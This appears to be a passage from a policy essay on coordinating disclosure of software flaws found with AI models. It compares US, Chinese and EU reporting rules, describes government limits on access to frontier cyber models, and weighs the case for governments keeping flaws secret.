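A store of unpatched flaws would also attract thieves. Greig (2026) reports in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* that intruders got into some systems at the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network in November. No public evidence connects the breach to Gold Eagle, whose reports go through a system at Carnegie Mellon, but it won't reassure a company deciding whether to disclose its most serious flaws.

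Companies also have legal worries. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) cites a lawyer who warned that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The main protection is a 2015 law on sharing cyber security information, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. The senior White House official said that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". The law firm Wiley Rein advised participants in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) to check whether the law covers what they share and to look for protection in contracts if it doesn't.

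### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump described its task as coordinating federal efforts to keep America ahead in "Super Intelligence", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). That description doesn't mention software flaws.

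The Force is known to have been involved in one disclosure, the PHP case, in which responders informed it before the release. OpenAI's account doesn't show that the Force chose recipients, changed the date or asked for anything, but its membership suggests that it could do more. Bessent's department houses Gold Eagle, and Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, so a flaw reported to the Force reaches both people who defend systems and people who break into them. The division of work may change again, because the White House was reorganising its cyber security structure in November after a change of leadership, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026).

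### How voluntary is it?

Before the order, companies decided how much to involve the government. Anthropic briefed CISA and other agencies on Mythos Preview in April, and a company official told Defense One (2026) that briefing them early had been a priority "from the start".

On 12 June, ten days after the order ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) explains that the ban also covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company cut off access for everyone. The administration feared that attackers would get around the models' safeguards. Two weeks later it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and by the end of the month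 it had relaxed the controls for other users. Anthropic then promised to give the authorities its future frontier models before release.

OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved, the first such request before a launch. OpenAI agreed and let the government vet its list of companies, according to NPR's *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*. But it objected to making this "the long-term default", saying that the restriction keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and other users, Cybersecurity Dive reports. OpenAI also loses sales during a restricted release, but its objection could still be valid.

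In July, CNBC reported that the lists of partners for Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber models would need explicit government approval. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that taking part is voluntary. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* sides with CNBC, given what had happened in June. The official may be right about the law, but a company that has just lost its best product for two weeks will probably submit its list even if no one can require it to.

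The government finished the framework for early access in August and showed it to the leading AI companies, but chose not to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the public could not see which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. The test itself could reasonably stay secret, since a developer could train a model to score just below a known threshold. But that doesn't justify hiding the rules for choosing partners, because a water supplier can't make itself more important by reading them.

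Secret rules also favour companies with good connections. Neil Chilson, a former official at the US Federal Trade Commission, told Bloomberg Government in *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* that companies would end up "competing for political favors" instead of building better tools. An AI company that picks its own partners can play favourites too, but its customers can go to a rival, an option they lose if one government approves every list.

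### Access for other governments

Britain could get access in several ways, including through its AI Security Institute's tests and the government partnership on public-sector defence. In April, OpenAI also began briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, to get them vetted and signed up for GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

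The EU is not part of that partnership. Its cyber security agency, ENISA, reportedly joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing in June, two months after the first American companies. An agency with access can scan shared software or advise operators, but a hospital in Lyon still can't use the model itself. Britain's access is also limited, because it covers testing a model's abilities but not using them on a water company's network.

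Such access also depends on the US government. The June ban singled out foreigners, and the American companies and agencies on the government's list got Mythos 5 back first. NPR reports that those companies' foreign employees could use it too. So for a few days, a French engineer could use Mythos 5 at a listed American bank but not at a French one. European regulators can set conditions for companies that do business in Europe, but they can't order an American company to break US export rules.

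Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could count as trusted partners under the August framework. The EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

One argument for putting the home country first is that every extra country adds people who might leak or misuse the model. But countries use much of the same software. When American defenders use a model to find and fix a flaw in a widely used library, operators elsewhere need the fix at the same time, even if they never get the model.

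### Two volunteers and half the world's servers

If the two volunteers who maintain the library in the water utility's case learned of a flaw that affects half the world's servers, they would have to decide, alongside their other jobs, which cloud companies, banks and governments hear about it first, because OpenAI's procedure leaves the final decision to maintainers.

A project's maintainers know the code, but they are otherwise poorly suited to decide who gets early notice. They can't assess hundreds of requests, a large company could pressure them to include it, and nobody chose them to act for the public. An AI company could contact the large hosts, as OpenAI did in the PHP case, but many of those hosts are its customers or competitors. A government could alert its essential services, though it would probably put its own country first.

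A coordinator is the best choice, provided it has enough staff. The volunteers could agree in writing to let it decide who is on the list of recipients, while they keep control of the patch and have a day to object to any name. If they don't answer, the finder should go to the coordinator after two or three days. Anthropic plans to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days of silence, which is reasonable for an ordinary flaw but too slow for this one.

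If the volunteers who maintain critical software refuse to let anyone else know about a flaw, their wishes should carry less weight than they would for a minor program. The coordinator could tell a few distributors and hosting companies anyway, but the volunteers might then stop work on the patch, and an outsider's patch might break a large share of the world's servers. Offering the volunteers money and engineers first would avoid most of these conflicts.

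### The customer who wants to hear first

Suppose an AI company finds the flaw, and a bank that pays the company $20 million a year asks to be told first. The bank has a case, because it is critical infrastructure, has staff on call, and keeps secrets well.

If a bank that is an AI company's customer asks the company for early notice of a flaw, the company should not decide whether to give it, even if it would decide correctly. If it tells the bank, other banks will suspect that the bank paid for the notice, and nobody can prove otherwise. The company should pass the request to the maintainer or coordinator and say that it comes from a customer. The maintainer or coordinator should then ask whether they would tell an equally important bank that pays the company nothing. If they would, they should tell both banks at the same time.

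Maintainers can also face pressure to favour some organisations. The PHP Foundation wants companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security work, and a large sponsor may come to expect a warning in return. A commercial coordinator may face similar pressure from its customers, and a government might favour a bank with friends in the Treasury. A publicly funded coordinator has less to gain from granting such favours than the other three, though it would find it hard to refuse the agency that funds it.

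Even with a ban on selling early notice, the bank could pay for a strong model, scan the library and find the flaw itself. As the finder, it would be free to protect its own systems. To avoid selling a head start in this way, the AI company could require customers, as a condition of access, to report flaws in shared code to the maintainer within a day or two.

### Rules, appeals and reports

Four safeguards could make any of these decision-makers more trustworthy: published criteria, appeals, outside members and reports after the event.

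Publishing the criteria for access is the easiest safeguard against favouritism. Openwall publishes nine conditions for joining its private list, so a small Linux distribution can see why it doesn't qualify and what it would have to change. Vague criteria such as "trusted partner" don't prevent favouritism. Criteria work better with examples, such as whether a regional hosting company with 5,000 customers qualifies.

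Appeals suit decisions about membership of a standing list or access to a model much better than decisions about who hears of a single flaw. Membership and access last for months, which leaves time for a review within two weeks. An organisation left out of a single disclosure can't appeal if it doesn't know about the flaw, and a seven-day embargo would end before anyone heard the case. The reviewers should not work for the company or agency that made the refusal. The June order creates no right to sue, so any right of appeal under its framework would have to come from the framework itself or from Congress.

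Outside members could bring knowledge that maintainers and AI companies lack. A hospital engineer would know that an X-ray archive can't restart during the day, and someone from a small country might ask why every recipient is American. But at the leak rate assumed earlier, bringing five more people into a live case would add about a 3 percent chance of a leak over 30 days. They could do most of the same good without access to live cases, by writing the criteria and auditing closed cases.

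Reports after the event would probably do the most good, because they let others check whether the criteria were actually followed. Each report would list who was told of the flaw and when, who asked for early access and was refused, who had paid the decision-maker, and when attacks began. In the PHP case, a report could show whether the maker of the hacked firewalls had early notice. Some names may have to stay secret for a while, but a six-month delay would protect most of them.

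Gold Eagle needs to publish figures as well as names. Moussouris wants the government to record a baseline now, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". Gold Eagle could publish how many reports arrive, how many describe real flaws, and how long repairs take compared with similar flaws that never went through it. A fast average repair time alone would prove little, since the clearinghouse may attract flaws that suppliers would have fixed quickly anyway. The published reports would also need readers with some power over the decision-maker. Congress can cut Gold Eagle's funding, and finders can stop sending it flaws, but a small utility left off an AI company's list can do little more than complain.

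## Telling governments early

A government can protect infrastructure in ways that maintainers and AI companies can't. It can warn every water utility in the country at once, pass on what it knows about attackers, and order its own departments to install a patch, as CISA did with the PHP flaws. It needs to hear of a flaw early to prepare any of this before the flaw is published.

Some government agencies break into computers as part of their work, and they may prefer that a flaw they learn about stays unfixed. A flaw that would let a criminal into a hospital's network may also let an intelligence service into a foreign ministry's, and it works best while no patch exists.

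Even a government that only wants to defend could lose its store of unpatched flaws to thieves. In 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked secret attack tools belonging to the NSA, as Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) recounts. The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which used one of the leaked exploits, disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, so slow patching was partly to blame. But the NSA had reportedly used the flaw for more than five years before the patch, and Microsoft could have fixed it much sooner if the agency had reported it.

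### The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide what to do with the flaws it holds. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. The process dates from the Obama administration. The Trump administration published the process's charter in November 2017, amid what The Washington Times (2017) called growing concern about the hoarding of exploits.

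Under the charter, an agency that learns of a new and unpublished flaw submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The NSA, which runs the secretariat, circulates the submission to other agencies, which have five business days to say whether they have a stake. A board drawn from about ten departments and agencies, including Homeland Security, the Treasury, Energy and the CIA, then decides, by majority vote if it can't reach consensus. If the board chooses to disclose the flaw, the maker should hear within seven business days where possible. If it keeps the flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year.

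The charter lists four groups of considerations:

- **Defence:** how widely people use the product, how much harm an attack could do, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, and whether the maker would produce a patch that users would install.
- **Intelligence, law enforcement and military operations:** how useful the flaw is, whether other means would do the same job, and whether disclosure would reveal how an agency works.
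- **Commerce:** the risk to the government's relations with industry if its knowledge of the flaw came out.
- **International partnerships:** the same risk to relations with other countries.

According to the charter, disclosure is clearly in the national interest in the vast majority of cases. But it gives the considerations no weights.

The charter's exceptions matter as much as its criteria. Sensitive operations and agreements with partners can exempt a flaw from the normal process, under terms in a secret annex. In 2016, before the charter, the FBI paid for a way into an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers, then said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it hadn't bought the technical details. The charter also leaves out devices designed without security, including much old industrial equipment.

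Another, more reassuring exception covers flaws that come from security researchers or incident response and that the people handling them intend to disclose quickly. These flaws do not go before the board, so a researcher who reports one to CISA for coordinated disclosure isn't handing it to a panel that might vote to keep it secret. But the exception doesn't expressly forbid another agency from using the flaw before it is disclosed. The government should say whether the exception covers everything that reaches the Gold Eagle clearinghouse.

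The 2017 charter still appears to be the latest public version. It is a policy, so a president can change it without Congress, although Congress requires yearly reports on how agencies use it. The first public count covered 2023, when the government disclosed 39 flaws. It did not reveal how many it kept secret. The security company Rapid7 has called for updating the process because of AI, and the volume of cases is one good reason to do so. If an agency found flaws as fast as Anthropic reports them, about 21 a day, it would send about 630 cases a month to a board that normally meets once a month.

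### China's two-day rule

Since 1 September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. The deadline applies even if nobody has exploited the flaw and no patch exists.

*Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) summarises the other duties. The maker must verify and repair the flaw promptly, tell its suppliers if the fault is in their component, and tell customers who need to act. If it refuses to correct a breach, or the breach has serious consequences, it faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000).

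Independent finders do not have to report flaws to the ministry, though the rules encourage it. They may not publish a flaw before the maker has dealt with it, unless the authorities agree, and they may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai could therefore tell an American company about a flaw in its firewall, but apparently could not ask CERT/CC to coordinate the disclosure. If the company does business in China, it would then have to report the flaw to the ministry.

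The rules seem unchanged. Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* lists them as in force, and Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) still include them in their guide to Chinese law in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

There is strong evidence that Chinese intelligence services can see at least some of the reports. The rules require the ministry to share them with the Ministry of Public Security and with CNCERT/CC, the national response team. In *Sleight of hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found that CNCERT/CC gives flaw data to partners that include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security (China's main civilian intelligence service) and a military contractor connected to the hack of the American insurer Anthem. Cary told The Record that an American equivalent would be requiring companies to report flaws to CISA and having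 the CIA and NSA help run the database.

Evidence that the services use these particular reports is weaker. In 2017, the security company Recorded Future found signs that the Ministry of State Security delayed publishing serious flaws so that its hackers could use them. But those flaws came from the ministry's own database, which relied on voluntary reports, and the finding predates the two-day rule by four years. In 2022, Microsoft reported that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and called the rule a "likely" cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

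A rise in Chinese zero-days is also hard to attribute to the two-day rule, because the Ministry of State Security has other sources of flaws. The 151 partner companies of its database must supply them. From the membership conditions, Cary and Del Rosso calculate that the database receives at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. Such a rise could come from those submissions or from hackers becoming more skilled.

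CNCERT/CC's public database of flaws in industrial control systems grew by a few hundred entries a year from 2018 to 2020, but by ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso infer that the industry ministry was not passing reports on to the makers, because the makers would have released patches, and the flaws would then have appeared in the database. At least one foreign company said it was receiving far fewer reports from China while it handed over its own. This is good evidence that defenders lost information, but it doesn't show that spies used that information. Some researchers may have stopped reporting.

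Companies have reason to comply quickly. The industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba for six months, apparently because the company hadn't promptly and directly reported a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library. Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) notes that the legal basis for the suspension is unclear.

There is no public evidence tracing a specific flaw from a maker's report to an attack. Still, an intelligence service is unlikely to ignore reports of new flaws that it can read, and makers would be wise to plan for it to use them. The system may also help Chinese defenders. If security companies can see the reports, which Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm, they can write rules to detect attacks before a patch exists.

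### The EU's 24-hour rule

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 is narrower. Makers have to report a flaw only once they learn that attackers are exploiting it. They then have 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a patch or workaround. Makers must also tell affected users.

NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that the reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before the Act's technical requirements for products take effect. A supplementary regulation, in force since May, sets out when authorities may delay sharing a report, but does not change the start date or the deadlines.

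The early warning needs to contain little more than the fact that attackers are exploiting the flaw and the countries where the maker sells the product. The 72-hour notification adds the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and what users can do. Someone who stole these reports would learn less from them than from a researcher's full report with a proof of concept. Attackers also already know about the flaw by then, so a leak would reveal less.

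A customer's complaint or a news story can start the time limit for reporting, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026). The duty to report also continues after the maker stops supporting a product. So the maker of a 15-year-old controller may have to report attacks on a device it will never repair, though the report at least lets the authorities warn the owners.

Reports under the Act would have given Europe's authorities no reliable head start on PHP2Shell. The Act counts a flaw as actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The early attempts against decoys probably didn't meet that test. The break-ins to firewalls did, but the first ones with known dates came after the patch.

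### Who in Europe gets the report, and when they may hold it back

The maker files its report on a single platform run by ENISA. The report goes at the same time to ENISA and to the national response team in the country where the maker has its main EU base. That team must pass it without delay to its counterparts wherever the maker sells the product.

The team may delay this onward sharing under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026). It has to judge that the security risk of sharing outweighs the benefit and that handling restrictions, such as the Traffic Light Protocol, would not be enough. At least one of these conditions must also hold:

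- The maker expects to have a patch or other effective remedy within 72 hours.
- The report contains enough to build an exploit.
- The team can give its counterparts enough to protect people without sending the full report.
- The team is an intermediary in a coordinated disclosure, and the parties have not yet agreed to share the information.

It can also hold a report back from a national team that intruders have compromised or that can't keep secrets, and from everyone if intruders may have compromised the platform itself. ENISA normally still sees the report, but it gets only an outline of the 72-hour notification if the maker indicates that attackers have used the flaw in just one member state, or that sharing would harm that state's essential interests or create an imminent high risk.

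AI could make the condition about exploits apply much more often. The Commission expected it to apply in "rare cases", for example when the vulnerable version of a program differs only slightly from a safe one. A capable model can now build exploits from much less information, so a cautious team could argue that nearly every useful report qualifies. The team would usually do better to rely on the next condition and send its counterparts a workaround.

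### The three systems compared

| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An agency holds a new, unpublished flaw | A maker learns of a flaw in its product | A maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product |
| Deadline | None for makers. The government tells the maker within seven business days of a decision to disclose, where possible | Two days | 24 hours, 72 hours, and 14 days after a remedy |
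| Recipient | The agencies on the board, then the maker if they disclose | The industry ministry, then the Ministry of Public Security and CNCERT/CC | A national response team and ENISA, then other national teams |
| Limits on government use | Agencies may use a flaw that the board lets them keep | None in Duan and Xie's summary | No express ban on intelligence use in the reporting articles |
| Protection of the data | Government secrecy rules | A platform with restricted access, and a ban on leaks by those who collect flaws | Need-to-know sharing of unpatched flaws, and grounds for delay |

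None of the three clearly separates defence from spying. The EU's rule does the most to limit the temptation to use reported flaws for spying, mainly because it collects so little. A flaw that attackers are already using is worth less to an intelligence service than one nobody else knows.

### One flaw in a product sold everywhere

Suppose a company in Munich makes a remote-access appliance and sells it in all three places. On day 0, a researcher working with an AI model reports a flaw that nobody has exploited. The company confirms it that day and expects to release a patch on day 40.

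The company must tell the Chinese ministry by day 2. It doesn't have to tell the EU, though it may report the flaw voluntarily without taking on new obligations. It doesn't have to tell the US government either, and the equities process doesn't apply because no American agency holds the flaw. If nothing else happens, China's government knows about the flaw 38 days before the other two. If attackers start using the flaw and the company finds out on day 21, it must tell the EU by day 22, but telling the US is still voluntary.

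The company could give European and American authorities equal notice by telling them on day 2 as well. But the EU handles voluntary reports under the same sharing procedure as compulsory ones, so one report could reach all 27 member states. At the leak rate assumed earlier, the chance that at least one of 27 national teams leaked the flaw by day 40 would be about 19 percent. The company could ask its national team to hold the report back, but the team would decide.

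Cary and Del Rosso argue against making companies tell CISA whatever they tell China. They point out that the US government can't defend private networks, and that in 2018 and 2019 makers took only about nine days to patch a reported flaw. That figure is a poor guide to infrastructure, where an appliance maker may need weeks and a utility months. But they are right that a report helps only if somebody can act on it. It would make sense for the Munich company to tell the American and European authorities a few days before publication, once it has a workaround they can send to utilities. Signs of an attack would justify telling them at once.

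The company should also patch the flaw more quickly because it has reported it to Beijing. From day 2, it can't rule out that a very capable intelligence service knows about the flaw, and every extra week of embargo leaves that service's targets exposed. The researcher can help by sending a proposed patch with her report. An AI company that reports thousands of flaws should expect some to reach the Chinese ministry in this way, however carefully it chooses its own recipients.

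An American maker may also need a US licence before it can report a flaw to the Chinese government. Linklaters' *US China tech between an IT rock and a hard place* describes a US export rule from May 2022 that requires a licence for some disclosures of flaws to bodies linked to that government. If the rule covers the maker's report, the maker could not count on getting a licence within the two days that China allows for reporting.

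### Whether AI weakens the case for keeping flaws

The case for keeping a flaw secret depends on nobody else finding it. American officials have called such a flaw "nobody but us", meaning that only the NSA has the skill or resources to use it. AI makes relying on this much riskier. At RAND's rate of rediscovery, a flaw that the government keeps secret has about a 6 percent chance of becoming known to others before the board's first yearly review. At the pessimistic rate based on Samba's duplicate reports, the chance is 84 percent. The board would have to review the flaw after 12 days to keep the chance at 6 percent.

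A government also gains less than it used to by keeping a flaw secret. The software's maker may find the flaw with its own model and patch it, as Mozilla did with hundreds of flaws in Firefox. And an agency that discloses a flaw can search for a replacement more easily. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a growing tension between the interests of attack and defence as both the US and China gain AI that finds flaws. It favours coordinating disclosure nationally and internationally.

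The counterargument is that flaws have become so plentiful that disclosing one hardly matters. If a program contains a thousand usable flaws, an attacker who loses one can use another, while the agency has given up a tool that worked. The number of flaws reported across GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, quadrupled in the first three months of 2026 compared with the previous 90 days, according to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026). But CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* cites VulnCheck's finding that attackers were no more likely to exploit AI-found flaws than others in the first half of the year.

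The disagreement about whether to disclose a flaw depends on how many usable flaws the program has and how many of them attackers will find. If a program has two and attackers will find one, there is a 50 percent chance that it is the one the agency is keeping secret, and disclosing that flaw could leave them with none. If the program has 1,000 and attackers will find ten, the chance is 1 percent, so keeping the flaw secret is fairly safe and disclosing it achieves little. If they will find 900 of the 1,000, they will probably find the agency's flaw too, but disclosing it still leaves them about 899.

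The abundance argument is strongest in that last case, because rediscovery is common and a single disclosure is still almost useless. But if an agency's models can find hundreds of flaws in a program, it can report them all instead of just one, which would take away a large part of what attackers have. Abundance also gives the agency little reason to keep any particular flaw secret, since it could easily find more.

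The government has the best evidence on rediscovery. It could calculate what percentage of the flaws it kept secret in 2023 were found by others within a year, and do the same for 2025. It could publish the two percentages without revealing any flaw. Both would be minimums, since some finders don't report what they find, but a large rise would mean that yearly reviews are too infrequent.

An agency could also test each flaw before deciding whether to tell the program's maker. It would run the best openly available models on the program, on its own isolated machines and without hints, to see whether they find the flaw and at what cost. If a model that anyone can download finds it for a few hundred dollars, the agency should tell the maker. If the models don't find it, the result is less conclusive, because a foreign intelligence service may have better models or search for longer.

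Researchers could test whether usable flaws are abundant by tracking what attackers do after a patch. If attackers switch to another flaw in the same product within days, disclosing a single flaw achieves little. If attacks on the product fall for months, usable flaws are scarcer than the totals suggest. GitHub's figures can't answer this question because most reported flaws are useless to attackers. The withdrawals from the Pwn2Own contest after Mozilla patched one Firefox flaw suggest that usable flaws are scarce, but this is only one case.

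Until there are better figures, whether a government discloses a flaw or keeps it secret should depend on who uses the product. It could still plausibly keep a flaw in equipment used almost entirely by a foreign military. If the country's own hospitals and water utilities run the software, the government should tell the maker, because those operators will need months to install a patch. If it keeps a flaw anyway, it should repeat the test whenever a stronger open model comes out, without waiting for the yearly review.
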